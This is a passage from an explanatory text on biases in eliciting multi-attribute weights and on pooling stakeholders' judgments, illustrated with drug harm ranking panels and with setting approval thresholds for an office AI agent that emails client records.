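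Once the manager has approved a set of rates, the deployer should recalculate the weights when a range changes rather than ask her for new ones. If the card limit rises from $2,000 to $4,000 and her value function stays linear, the money weight doubles. According to Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, Otway and Edwards did this kind of calculation in 1977 for nuclear waste sites, because experts had given weights for ranges that were often much wider than the differences between the actual sites. The calculation keeps any mistakes in the original rates, and the manager still has to confirm that a dollar between $2,000 and $4,000 is as bad as one below $2,000.

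### Checking for range insensitivity

The questions should state both ends of each range in concrete terms, such as "200 clients' records" and "10 hours of a reviewer's time". This alone is not enough, since the students in 1978 also saw the ranges. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected that the word "importance" confused the students, because people use it for things that don't vary with the situation. They suggested leaving the word out and asking how much more someone would like one change from worst to best than another.

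The analyst can then test the result by asking for a trade-off or a price for an amount the agent is likely to meet, such as 20 exposed records, because that question doesn't mention the end of the range. If the manager says exposing 20 records is only as bad as 60 minutes of review, instead of 240, the range of 200 may have produced a rate she doesn't believe. Trade-offs also have a fault. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found that they give the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods do. For the office agent, that attribute is records.

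Pöyhönen (1998) observed in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* that methods with the same theoretical basis still produce different weights, so a mismatch between methods doesn't prove that anyone ignored the range. To test for range insensitivity directly, the analyst has to keep the method the same and change only the range.

With one manager, this means repeating the swing questions with a range of 100 records, preferably on another day so that she doesn't answer from memory. With a large group of clients, the analyst can randomly assign half of them to each version. This removes the memory problem but requires enough people for their real differences to average out.

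Suppose the manager's answers give 12 minutes per record with the first range and 18 with the second. The agent would ask for approval of emails with 32 or more records at the first rate, and 21 or more at the second. The analyst can't calculate her true rate from these two numbers, because both may be wrong. He can show her an email with 25 records, explain that the agent would ask about it at only one of the two rates, and ask whether she wants to see it before it goes out.

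## Other biases in weight judgments

Even a manager who adjusts fully to every range can give weights that misstate her views, because her answers also depend on how finely the analyst divides the list of harms, which number she starts from, how she feels about a harm and what she wants the agent to do.

### Splitting

Suppose a security engineer finds "records exposed" too crude and replaces it with three attributes: email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. The three weights should add up to the old one because the possible harm is the same, but on average people give them more in total. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight three objectives that were broken down into three, four, five or six attributes. The more detailed objectives got significantly more weight under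 several methods, though the effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived weights from judgments of whole options. The researchers suggest that spelling an attribute out makes it easier to notice and recall.

Privacy is easier to subdivide than reviewer time, so splitting will probably make the agent ask too often about records. The risk is greatest if the security team writes the list, because it knows the most ways data can leak. Splitting reviewer time into checks on emails, payments and files would make the agent ask too rarely about every harm.

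Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain the effect with an anchor-and-adjust model. A person starts by giving every attribute in a group an equal share, then moves towards her real preferences but stops too soon. A simple formula for this idea is

e = (1 − a)/n + a × t

Here e is the weight she states, t is the weight that reflects her views, n is the number of attributes in the group, and a is how far she adjusts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

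As an invented example, suppose the office manager weights only records, money and reviewer time, with the usual ranges, and adjusts halfway, so a is 0.5:

| | Real weight | Stated weight, three attributes | Stated weight, records split into three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, in total | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.550 |
| Money | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.250 |
| Reviewer time | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.200 |
| Reviewer minutes per record | 7.5 | 4.7 | 8.25 |

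Splitting raises the starting share of records from one third to three fifths, and half of that increase remains in her answers.

An analyst who has both sets of answers can work out the stakeholder's real weights. The starting share of records rose by 0.267 and her stated weight rose by 0.133, about half as much, so she adjusted halfway from the starting share to her real weight. To correct the last column, the analyst subtracts half of each starting share and divides the result by 0.5. For records this gives (0.55 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.5, her real weight.

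Jacobi and Hobbs also collected two sets of weights from each person. Employees of an electric utility weighted environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system, once from a flat list and once through a hierarchy, in which people weight broad groups and then the attributes within each group. The results supported the model, which is some evidence for the explanation, but nobody can check the corrected weights against the employees' real ones. If the office manager simply changed her mind between sessions, the formula would correct the change as if it were bias. It is safer to show her the corrected rate beside the two she gave and ask which she would defend.

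The correction also has to be specific to the person, so a deployer can't apply a standard discount to every harm that someone has split. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the evidence for splitting bias comes from group averages, which don't describe individuals and tend towards even weights. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, dividing an attribute could raise or lower its weight. The paper suggests that people's answers mainly show how they rank the attributes and only partly show how strongly they care about them.

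To prevent the problem, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend describing all objectives in similar detail, which is easier if several stakeholders contribute to the list. They also prefer ratio judgments to handing out a fixed number of points.

### Equalising

The middle column of the table shows equalising bias, the tendency to give every attribute a similar weight. Nobody has split an attribute, but the weights have moved closer together, so a record counts as 4.7 minutes instead of 7.5. If reviewer time deserves the lowest weight, as in the example, every other harm loses value relative to it and the agent asks for approval too seldom. A harm that deserves less weight than reviewer time would gain value relative to it, and the agent would ask about that harm too often.

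Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested five methods on 146 university students choosing a form of public transport. The methods were the AHP, the best-worst method, SMART, swing weighting and point allocation, in which people divide a fixed total among the attributes. The AHP and the best-worst method showed less equalising bias than the other three. Using a hierarchy instead of a flat list reduced the bias in all five methods, by varying amounts.

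Less equal weights aren't necessarily more accurate. The AHP's 1-to-9 scale can exaggerate ratios, and multiplying weights down a hierarchy spreads them out. Suppose the three kinds of record in the example deserve equal weight. If the manager gives records as a group a weight of 0.417 and divides it evenly, each kind gets 0.139, so money counts 2.3 times as much as phone numbers. On the flat list, money counts 1.4 times as much. Her real ratio is 1.8, so the flat list understates it and the hierarchy overstates it.

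Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest ranking the attributes before giving ratios, and choosing ranges that deserve similar weights. At the manager's original swing rates, exposing 50 records, losing $1,000, misleading 31 people and destroying 10 hours of work are each about as bad as 600 minutes of review. If those amounts were the ranges, equal weights would be correct, so equalising would do no damage. But the analyst has to know the rates already to choose the ranges, and a manager who gives everything 100 points out of habit would appear to confirm those rates.

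### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the number one starts from. Swing weighting starts at 100 points and works down, while SMART starts at 10 and works up. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) cites an earlier example in which a participant gave the same three attributes 100, 90 and 70 points with swing weighting but 40, 20 and 10 with SMART. The top attribute counted 1.4 times as much as the bottom one under swing weighting and four times as much under SMART. If these two attributes were records and reviewer time for the office agent, a record would count as 4.3 minutes under swing weighting and 12 under SMART, and the agent would start asking at 88 records and 32 records respectively.

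In one experiment, 146 students in Tehran weighted attributes of four ways to travel across the city. Each student used SMART, swing weighting and the best-worst method, in random order. SMART gave lower weights than swing weighting to the least important attributes and higher weights to the most important ones. The starting number may not explain all of this difference, because people also judge importance in SMART but changes across a range in swing weighting.

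In *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, Rezaei (2020) compared the accuracy of the two methods by having students estimate known quantities from graphics. Both methods overstated small quantities and understated large ones, though SMART was slightly closer to the true values, by about 0.02 at each end. If the same happens with harms, the manager's swing rate of 12 minutes per record is too low and the agent asks too seldom. But judging a visible quantity is quite different from judging how bad a leak would be.

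The 2022 paper proposes the best-worst method as a remedy because it uses both the most and the least important attributes as references. The method produced weights that were further apart than those from SMART or swing weighting, but it is uncertain whether they were more accurate, since the students' real weights were unknown. The paper's mathematical model doesn't settle this, because it assumes that people using SMART understate the minor attributes most, which would make SMART's weights too far apart instead of too close together.

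The trade-off method has no starting score, but the analyst still has to start the questions at some level, and that level can bias the answer. In the earlier trade-off between records and review time, a manager whose real answer is 150 records may stop at 160 if the questions start at 200 and go down, so a record counts as 15 minutes instead of 12. If the questions start at zero and go up, the manager may stop at 140, and a record counts as 10 minutes.

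Sun and colleagues tested whether the choice of reference attribute affects trade-off judgments. They recruited 440 people in six European countries to compare apartments by rent, commute length and distance to a shopping centre, and analysed the 336 complete and usable sets of answers. In one set of questions, participants improved the most important attribute from its worst level until the change was as good as a full improvement in another attribute. In the other set, they improved each of the other attributes to match a full improvement in the least important one. Stopping too soon makes the attribute being improved look more valuable than it is, so the middle attribute should get too little weight in the first set and too much in the second.

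The average weights followed that pattern:

| Reference | Most important attribute | Middle attribute | Least important attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important attribute | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both (best-worst trade-off) | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

One participant's answers made rent count 2.4 times as much as the commute, and the commute twice as much as the distance to the shops. Rent should then count 4.8 times as much as the distance to the shops, but the participant's direct comparison of the two gave a ratio of 4.

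Both sets include the same comparison between the most and least important attributes. If those are records and reviewer time for the office agent, changing the reference changes only the rates for the harms in between, not the rate for records. If money were the middle attribute, with the average weights from the study, a dollar would count as about 0.60 minutes with records as the reference and 0.86 minutes with reviewer time. A $500 loss would then count as about 300 minutes with the first reference and 430 with the second, so the agent would ask in only one of the two cases.

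Sun and colleagues conclude that using both references reduces anchoring. Their study gives good evidence that the reference matters, but weaker evidence that combining references fixes the problem. The combined weights mostly fall between the other two sets, as expected, because all three come from the same answers. With three attributes, the combined weight on the least important one always equals its weight in the second set. The researchers also kept the starting levels fixed, so errors in the value functions could explain part of the difference. They cite their earlier experiment on value functions, in which adding an opposite starting point or removing the starting point reduced the bias. An analyst can do something similar by approaching the manager's answer once from above and once from below.

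### Vivid harms and preferred outcomes

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call a bias motivational when liking or disliking an outcome shifts someone's judgment, consciously or not. They include the effect of strong feelings among these biases. For example, people may react far more to the first death in a terrorist attack than to the hundredth.

The office manager may similarly give records too many points if she spent last month apologising to clients for a leak. Deleted files rarely make anyone that upset, so the agent could ask too often about leaks and not often enough about deletions. But she may understand leaks better than colleagues who have never dealt with one, so her strong feelings don't prove her weight is wrong. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise analysts to check the answers with another method, ask people with different views and avoid loaded descriptions. For example,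 the form should say "200 clients' contact details reach a stranger" rather than "a devastating breach".

People may also choose weights to get a result they want. A manager who bought the agent to save time may overstate the value of reviewer time so that the agent rarely asks for approval. A security officer who never wanted the agent may understate it so that the agent asks often. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotal evidence of people skewing judgments to favour an option they prefer. Their example is of biased estimates of probabilities and impacts in risk assessments by Defra, the British environment department, so it doesn't show how far anyone would shift a weight.

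They consider all motivational biases hard to correct. One remedy for forecasts is a scoring rule, which rewards people for accurate probabilities, though the evidence that it works is mixed. Scoring rules can't be used for harm weights, because no later event shows that a weight was right. For weights, they recommend including stakeholders with different values and holding people accountable for their answers.

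The analyst could also collect the weights before showing the manager how many approval requests they would produce. If the manager then lowers the weight on records, the analyst should keep both versions and write down her reason. She may have realised that her first answer was too high, or she may just want fewer interruptions. Deliberate exaggeration is a particular problem when several people's weights are pooled.

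### A combined protocol

An analyst can combine these remedies in six steps:

| Step | Main bias it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State both ends of every range in neutral words | Range insensitivity and strong feelings | Experiments show that people still adjust too little to stated ranges; neutral wording is recommended practice |
| Rank the full ranges before giving any numbers | Equalising | Recommended practice; combined with a hierarchy, it generally produces less equal weights, which may not be more accurate |
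| Use both swing weighting and trade-offs | Errors specific to one method | Experiments show that methods disagree; using two as a check is recommended practice |
| Repeat the trade-offs with the least important attribute as the reference | Anchoring | Tested by Sun and colleagues, who found intermediate weights but could not compare them with real ones |
| Group the harms differently and ask again | Splitting | Jacobi and Hobbs tested a correction based on two groupings with utility employees |
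| Ask people with different interests | Motivational biases | Recommended practice |

No published study appears to have tested all six steps together. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt say that experimenters have tested few of the practices analysts use to counter bias, and *System debiasing*, a set of slides on the subject, notes very little work on reducing bias in practice. It is also unclear how large these biases are outside experiments. In *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000) were surprised to find no reports of them from real applications. They concluded that the risk existed but analysts had ignored it.

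For the office agent's five attributes, the protocol requires a ranking, four swing ratings and seven trade-offs, plus another set of ratings for the new grouping. A manager who does all of this in one sitting may get tired and start choosing answers just to finish sooner. The analyst can leave the ratings for the new grouping to another day.

The order of the steps may affect the weights, since the overall effect of biases depends on the sequence, according to the slides. If several people are giving weights, the analyst can randomly assign half to start with the flat list and half with the grouped one. If the two halves give clearly different rates for a record on their first list, the grouping is probably affecting the answers. The analyst can then show everyone both rates before the deployer chooses one.

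## Workshops and the pooling of different people's weights

The office manager, the employees who give the agent tasks and the clients whose records it handles all have a stake in what it does, and they may weight the harm of a leaked record quite differently. An analyst can interview them separately and combine their answers afterwards, or hold a decision conference. This is a workshop in which a group builds and weights a shared model with a facilitator's help and sees the results as it works.

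### What a decision conference adds

Suppose the manager and a client each weight the exposure of 200 records. The manager pictures a list of email addresses, and the client pictures bank details. If the analyst interviews them separately, their different weights look like a disagreement about values. In a workshop, the client would probably mention bank details while explaining her weight, and the group could agree on what a record contains before continuing.

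Participants also learn facts from each other that might lead them to change their weights. The employee may not know that the company has to write to every client after a leak, and the client may not know that an approval request can hold up an employee's work for an hour.

Software does the arithmetic during the meeting, and a projector shows the results to everyone. If the group gives reviewer time more points, the displayed value of a record drops, and anyone who finds the new value too low can object immediately.

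The facilitator runs the method and leaves the judgments to the group. They explain the swing question, notice when people start rating general importance instead, read the implied exchange rates aloud and ask quiet participants whether they agree. In *The Australian drug harms ranking study* (2019), facilitators guided 25 experts as they scored 22 drugs on 16 kinds of harm in open discussion and then weighted the harms. A deployer should choose a facilitator with no stake in the result. An employee of the company selling the agent, for example, would benefit from a high value for reviewer time.

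### Sixteen drugs and sixteen harms

Researchers in several countries have used decision conferences to put the different harms drugs cause, from overdoses to deforestation, on one scale. *Drug harms in Canada* (Crépault, Russell and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 20 experts from six provinces who met in Toronto on 10 and 11 November 2024. Most worked in fields such as addiction medicine and epidemiology, and some had lived experience of substance use. The 20 include the facilitator, decision analyst Lawrence Phillips.

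The panel first confirmed that it was measuring the total harm each drug does in Canada through non-medical use, considered separately from other drugs and assuming an average user who takes it in the most common way. For each type of harm, the panel gave 100 to the drug that causes the most and scored the others in proportion, so a drug with 50 does half as much. Members drew on data such as emergency visits and traffic collisions. The panel estimated the number of users of some illegal drugs because there were no official figures.

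The panel then used swing weighting to compare the harms in stages. Among the four physical harms to users, it judged drug-related mortality (deaths from causes such as cancer and traffic accidents) the most important and gave it 100. It scored overdose deaths and two kinds of damage to health relative to it. Next, it compared groups of harms, such as physical, mental and social harms to users. Finally, it compared all harm to users with all harm to others, and the researchers scaled the 16 weights to add up to 100.

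With this kind of grouping, a harm's weight is the product of its shares at each stage. As an invented example, suppose harm to users gets 60% of the total weight, physical harms get half of that, and drug-related mortality gets 40% of the physical group. Drug-related mortality then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12 out of 100.

The comparison between the largest groups of harms is the hardest to picture, yet it changes every weight. A workshop on the office agent might put exposed records and misled people under harm to outsiders, and money, rework and reviewer time under harm to the company. The manager's swing points come to 140 for harm to outsiders and 100 for harm to the company. If the workshop decided that harm to outsiders was twice as bad as harm to the company and changed nothing else, the weight of an exposed record would rise from 12 reviewer minutes to about 17.

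Alcohol scored as the most harmful drug in Canada, with 79 points out of 100. Tobacco followed with 45, nonprescription opioids (mainly illicit fentanyl) with 33, cocaine and methamphetamine with 19 each, and cannabis with 15. Alcohol ranked first on nine of the 16 harms.

Alcohol's lead doesn't depend much on the exact weights. Moving one point of weight from one harm to another can narrow the gap between two drugs by at most two points, so the panel would have had to move at least 17 of its 100 points for tobacco to catch up. Cocaine and methamphetamine were only 0.1 points apart, so a tiny change in the weights could reverse their order. Some members thought the panel had underestimated how many people use methamphetamine, and a higher estimate would have put it above cocaine.

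An approval rule has no cushion like alcohol's lead, because any change in a weight moves the point at which the agent asks.

Crépault and colleagues also note that their top six drugs rank in the same order as in a national study of what drug use costs Canada. The panel could use such data when it scored the drugs, so the match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements. It also supports the ranking more than the weights, since quite different weights could produce the same order.

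### Participants change the list of harms

The Canadian researchers adapted the list from a 2010 British study with the help of two of its authors, including Phillips. The panel cut "community", which covered declining social cohesion and reputation, because it seemed redundant. It added withdrawal symptoms, which it thought were missing.

In *A drug harms ranking study for Aotearoa New Zealand*, Crossin explains that her team created two new harms, "spiritual harm" and "intergenerational harm", to better reflect a Māori worldview. The team planned to use them only in a separate analysis for Māori, but the panel of 23 experts found them valuable and applied them to the whole population.

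The choice of which harms to include can matter as much as the weights. Damage to the community was one of the two largest contributors to alcohol's score in New Zealand, and it is the harm that the Canadian panel removed. The panel judged that other items already covered it, so including it would count the same damage twice. If that judgment was wrong, removing the harm had the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

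Clients might change the office agent's list too. A client might say that the worst part of a leak is hearing about it three weeks late, because someone could have used the data by then. The manager's list has no attribute for delay, so the group could add "days until the client knows". It should then redo all the weights instead of only adding one for the new attribute, and check for splitting bias, since two attributes about leaks may together get more weight than one would.

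Crossin's panel also argued about cocaine, which is scarce and expensive in New Zealand, so its typical users differ from those elsewhere. The researchers tested other assumptions and found that the results didn't change materially. A facilitator can often deal with disputes this way. If two people disagree about a figure, the group can try both figures and see whether the result changes before debating it at length.

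### Objections to the drug studies

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, object to how the British study added harm to users, measured per person, to harm to others, measured mostly for the whole country. The study gave the two kinds of harm weights of 0.46 and 0.54. Tobacco scored 26 overall and GHB, a recreational sedative, 19, although Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only 50,000 GHB users. Both drugs had 37 points for harm to users, so the difference in the number of users counted only under harm to others.

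Rolles and Measham made a similar objection in 2011. Crépault and colleagues responded by taking the number of users into account for every harm, which helps explain why tobacco came second in Canada. In the Australian study, cigarettes rose from fifth place to second in a similar supplementary analysis. The New Zealand study kept scores per user, partly because its data on drug use were incomplete.

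The change also gave the Canadian panel different ranges to weight. No drug can score above 100 on any harm, so alcohol's 52.4 points for harm to users mean that those harms have at least 52.4% of the total weight, compared with 46% in Britain. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Canadian panel was weighing the harm alcohol and tobacco do to millions of people, while the British panel was weighing harm to one user. The higher Canadian weight may reflect that difference, greater concern about harm to users, or both.

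The same confusion could arise with an agent. The approval rule is based on the harm from one wrong action. Suppose a client pictures ten leaks of 200 records each in a year, while the manager pictures 600 minutes of review for one action. If the analyst treats the client's points as a judgment about one leak, her rate per record will be ten times too high. The facilitator should ask everyone to imagine a single mistake.

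Caulkins and colleagues also argue that science can't determine the correct weights. The British panel weighted overdose deaths 80% as heavily as other drug-related deaths, which is a judgment about how much the deaths matter, not how many there are. The public therefore can't leave the weights to scientists without asking whether they share its values. Caulkins and colleagues also doubt that harms can simply be added. They compare a drug that causes dependence but no other harm to water, and a very dangerous drug that nobody wants to take to arsenic. A drug that is both very dangerous and causes dependence is much worse than either.

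They propose instead a table with a row for each drug and a column for each harm, so that policymakers can weigh the harms themselves. David Nutt, who led the British study, replied that the model was "good enough to be useful", according to Medical Xpress (2011). He argued that drug laws already place each drug at one point on a scale, so politicians are used to such estimates.

Nutt's reply is more convincing for an approval rule than for drug policy, because an agent has to ask or proceed within seconds, while Parliament can study a table for months. A table would still help workshop participants, who could look at the separate harms of a few typical mistakes and check whether the totals seem right.

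They also object that governments choose between policies rather than drugs. Knowing that alcohol does the most harm doesn't show whether a ban would reduce that harm. The approval rule largely avoids this problem because it compares the two available choices and counts only the share of harm that a review would prevent.

Similar results from several panels are less reassuring if the panels weren't independent. In *European rating of drug harms*, 40 experts gave scores that correlated well with the British panel's. But Dubljević (2018), in *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies*, points out that supporters of the method took part in the follow-up studies, so these weren't independent replications. The Canadian panel wasn't independent either, because Phillips ran the meeting. He may not have influenced anyone's judgment, but a new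 team might have chosen other harms or asked different questions. The results also vary. *US Drug Policy Does Not Align with Experts' Rankings of Drug Harms* (2026), Ohio State University's summary of an American study, lists alcohol fifth, after fentanyl, methamphetamine, crack and heroin.

### Pressure in the room

Open discussion lets people exchange reasons, but it also lets a confident or senior person sway the group. In an office, an employee may not want to say that a record is worth 4 minutes just after her manager has said 12. The Canadian panel settled its scores and weights collectively, so we can't tell from the totals how much its members would have disagreed if each had worked separately.

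The facilitator can have everyone write down their scores before the discussion, then show the spread without names. People with high and low scores can explain what they had in mind, and everyone scores again. Dubljević describes an early British drug study, published in 2007, that combined individual ratings with group discussion. Researchers analysed ratings from 29 experts and sent them to participants before 16 experts met to discuss the final rankings.

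The analyst should keep the answers from both before and after the discussion. If the employee moves from 4 minutes to 10 and explains that she hadn't known about the letters to clients, her second answer is probably better. If everyone moves to the manager's 12 and nobody can say why, the first answers deserve more attention. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons they can't put into words, so the analyst should ask them before deciding which answers to use.

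Showing results live also makes it easier to steer them, so the facilitator should save the agreed exchange rates before showing the group how many approval requests those rates would produce.

Citizens and clients can set weights too. Dubljević thinks experts have blind spots about drugs they have no personal experience of, and wants panels to include people who use drugs, pharmacists and general practitioners. In *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments*, a German study, one group of drug users rated the harms of 13 substances and another weighted the five kinds of harm.

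In a citizens' workshop about an agent, engineers would supply the facts and the citizens would judge how bad the harms are. With 15 volunteers, the result may depend on who turned up, so the deployer could hold two or three workshops with different people. If one group values a record at 10 minutes and another at 40, more sessions or a larger survey would be worth the cost.

### Eleven separate interviews

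Separate interviews avoid group pressure and are easier to schedule, but they leave the analyst with several sets of weights. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) used separate interviews to compare ways of supplying Ruhr University Bochum, in Germany, with carbon-free energy in 2045. They interviewed 16 people about their objectives and went back to 12 of them for weights. Two of the 12 answered jointly, so the study had 11 sets of swing weights for 11 attributes. Neither of the two utility company representatives took part in the second round.

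Most stakeholders gave economic performance the most weight and quality of life on campus the least, but their weights on costs, the environment and security of supply varied a lot. The researchers then ranked 691 possible energy systems for each stakeholder. No system was in everyone's top 10%, and the cheapest was in the top 10% for only three stakeholders.

The stakeholders did agree on some parts of the system. Every system in each stakeholder's top 10% used a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the university's data centre at full capacity, so the university could plan for both without settling whose weights were right.

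Stakeholders with similar rankings didn't come from the same institutional groups, so a deployer should be careful about assuming that all users, or all clients, share one opinion.

Some differences came from how people understood the attributes. One stakeholder gave energy diversity a weight of zero because more technologies might require more staff. But staff numbers were already a separate attribute, so the stakeholder seems to have counted staffing twice. Another gave diversity a low weight because they thought it should include supplier diversity. In a workshop, other people could have pointed out the overlap or agreed on a better definition. Bergup and colleagues suggest a joint workshop to discuss the trade-offs and look for compromises.

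Interviews followed by a workshop would also suit the office agent. The interviews record what people think before they hear from their manager, and the workshop can concentrate on the largest differences. The workshop can also test whether harms can be added together. The Bochum stakeholders largely rejected the idea that a good result on one objective fully makes up for a bad result on another, so the researchers used a formula in which good results offset bad ones less.

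### Turning three rates into one

Suppose that three groups still disagree after all this. Users, here the employees who give the agent its tasks, value an exposed record at 4 reviewer minutes. The deployer uses the office manager's 12. The affected parties, here the clients, say 60. All three figures are invented, and the common ways of combining them give quite different results:

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Minutes per record |
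|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (4 + 12 + 60) / 3 | 25.3 |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 4 × 12 × 60 | 14.2 |
| Median | Middle of 4, 12 and 60 | 12 |

With the threshold at 375 minutes, the agent would start asking at 15, 27 or 32 records respectively.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if the deployer wants to minimise the average of the three groups' expected losses. This assumes that a reviewer minute is worth the same to each group, which is doubtful. Employees wait during a review and the deployer pays for it, but clients give up very little by asking for 60 minutes instead of 30.

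The mean also depends on the unit. If the analyst had asked how many exposed records are as bad as an hour of review, groups with the same views would have answered 15, 5 and 1. The mean would be 7 records an hour, or 8.6 minutes per record instead of 25.3. Averaging normalised weights gives a third answer. If records and reviewer time were the only attributes, with ranges of 200 records and 600 minutes, the groups' weights on records would be 0.571, 0.800 and 0.952. Their average, 0.775, implies 10.3 minutes per record. Reporting only "the average weight" therefore omits a choice that can more than halve the rate.

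The geometric mean gives 14.2 minutes whichever way the analyst asks the question. It treats disagreements as ratios, so the step from 4 to 12 counts as much as the step from 20 to 60. This is reasonable if people mainly think in ratios, such as "three times as bad". But it gives the clients' high figure less influence than the arithmetic mean does, and the clients may see no reason to accept that.

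The median uses only the order of the answers, so it would be 12 whether the clients said 13 or 1,300. This is useful when very high or low figures are unreliable, but the median does not reflect how strongly the clients feel, even when their figure is sincere.

Medians can also conflict with each other when there are several harms. Suppose the users, the deployer and the clients value a dollar at 0.8, 0.6 and 1.2 minutes. The median is 0.8 minutes, and if the median for a record is 12 minutes, a record is worth $15. But the groups' own dollar values for a record are $5, $20 and $50, and the median of those is $20. Geometric means don't have this problem, and give about $17 either way.

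### Deliberate exaggeration

Each group may also guess that the analyst will pool the answers, and overstate its view to pull the result its way:

| What the groups say | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers: 4, 12 and 60 | 25.3 | 14.2 | 12 |
| Clients say 600 | 205.3 | 30.7 | 12 |
| Users say 0.4 | 24.1 | 6.6 | 12 |
| Users say 0 | 24.0 | 0 | 12 |
| Deployer says 4 | 22.7 | 9.9 | 4 |

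With an arithmetic mean, people gain mainly by exaggerating upwards. Clients who want the agent to use their rate of 60 can get it by answering 164. Users who want a rate of 4 can't bring the mean below 24, even by answering zero, because the clients' answer keeps it high.

With the geometric mean, clients would have to say 4,500 to get 60, which would probably make the analyst suspicious. But users could lower the rate to 4 by saying that a record is worth about five seconds. If they say zero, exposed records will never cause the agent to ask for approval. A zero can be honest, as the Bochum stakeholder's answer about energy diversity shows, so the analyst should ask about any zero before calculating a geometric mean.

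Neither users nor clients can move the median closer to their own rate by exaggerating. Users who want less than 12 still get 12 if they say zero, and clients who want more still get 12 if they say 600. The deployer, whose answer is in the middle, can choose any result from 4 to 60. If it wants 12, it has no reason to lie. But a deployer that wants fewer interruptions regardless of the harm can say 4 and get 4. Users and clients could also try to persuade the deployer in the workshop, since its answer decides the result.

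The analyst can make exaggeration harder by asking participants what their rates imply. At 60 minutes per record, preventing a leak of the 200-person file would justify 200 hours of a reviewer's time. Clients who hold that view can defend it, but at 600 minutes per record they would have to defend 2,000 hours. A workshop helps because people from the other groups can ask for their reasons. It can also increase exaggeration if participants see the first answers and adjust their own to cancel them out, which is another reason to collect the first answers privately.

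### Keeping the rates apart

Pooling is easiest to justify when the answers differ because of small errors, such as rounding 25 points to 20 or 30. If people are trying to express the same view and their errors go in different directions, a pooled figure is likely to be closer to that view than most of the individual answers. If the answers differ because one group pictures email addresses and another pictures bank details, the analyst should clarify the definition and ask again.

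If the groups understand the question and still disagree, the deployer should keep the three rates separate for as long as possible, because the agent doesn't always need a single rate. For an email that can only expose records, with the threshold still at 375 minutes, the agent can proceed with up to 6 records and must ask from 94 upwards under all three rates. The decision depends on which rate is used only for 7 to 93 records.

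A deployer could have the agent always ask in that range, which in effect adopts the clients' rate. It could also use the manager's rate and explain to clients why the agent may put up to 31 of their records at risk without asking. Using 14.2 minutes would lower that limit to 26 records, but the deployer would still have to justify the limit to clients, and saying that it comes from the geometric mean of three answers would be a poor justification.

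## Using the weights to decide when an agent asks

Whichever rates a deployer adopts, the software around the agent has to apply them to one action at a time. Suppose the office agent wants to email 20 clients the bank account number for paying their invoices. It could show all 20 addresses to every recipient, or give the wrong account number.

The calculation starts with a description of the action: who receives the email, what it contains and whether anyone could undo it. For each likely mistake, the software estimates the level of harm on every attribute and converts it to reviewer minutes. The office manager's rates are 12 minutes per exposed record, 19.2 per misled person and 0.6 per dollar. The software then multiplies the harm by the chance of the mistake and by the share of such mistakes that a review stops:

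| | Addresses visible to everyone | Wrong account number |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | 20 records exposed | 20 people misled, $1,000 lost |
| Harm in reviewer minutes | 240 | 384 + 600 = 984 |
| Chance of the mistake | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share that a review stops | 80% | 40% |
| Harm that a review prevents (minutes) | 1.92 | 1.97 |

A review therefore prevents about 3.9 minutes of harm on average and takes 3 minutes, so the agent asks. Neither mistake would justify a request on its own, so software that considered only the more likely one would have sent the email without asking. The counts should come from the email itself and the chances from logs, because models tend to overestimate their own accuracy.

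### The same 100 emails at three rates

Suppose the agent has 100 emails to send, and the only danger is that one goes to the wrong address. Each has a 1% chance of doing so. A review stops 80% of these errors and takes 3 minutes, so the agent asks when a misdirected email would do more than 375 minutes of harm. The users, the manager and the clients value an exposed record at 4, 12 and 60 minutes:

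| Records in the email | Number of emails | Harm at 4 minutes per record | Harm at 12 minutes | Harm at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 300 |
| 20 | 25 | 80 | 240 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 10 | 200 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 150 | 5 | 600 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| Break-even size | | About 94 records | About 31 records | About 6 records |
| Emails the agent asks about | | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Total review time (minutes) | | 15 | 45 | 120 |
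| Records still exposed, on average | | 14.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 |

With no reviews, the 100 emails would expose 20.5 records on average. Reviewing all of them would take 300 minutes, and they would still expose 4.1 records on average because reviewers miss a fifth of the errors.

The weight doesn't have to be exact. Any rate between 7.5 and 18.75 minutes per record leads to the same 15 requests, so it makes no difference here whether the deployer uses the manager's swing rate of 12, her corrected figure of 9 or the geometric mean of 14.2. Real emails come in more sizes, so a small change in the rate would change whether the agent asks about a few of them. But mistakes near the threshold lead to small losses. If a record is really worth 12 minutes and the agent uses 4, it skips ten reviews that would have taken 30 minutes in total and prevented 48 minutes of harm, a loss of 18 minutes over 100 emails.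 If the agent uses 60, the loss is 27 minutes.

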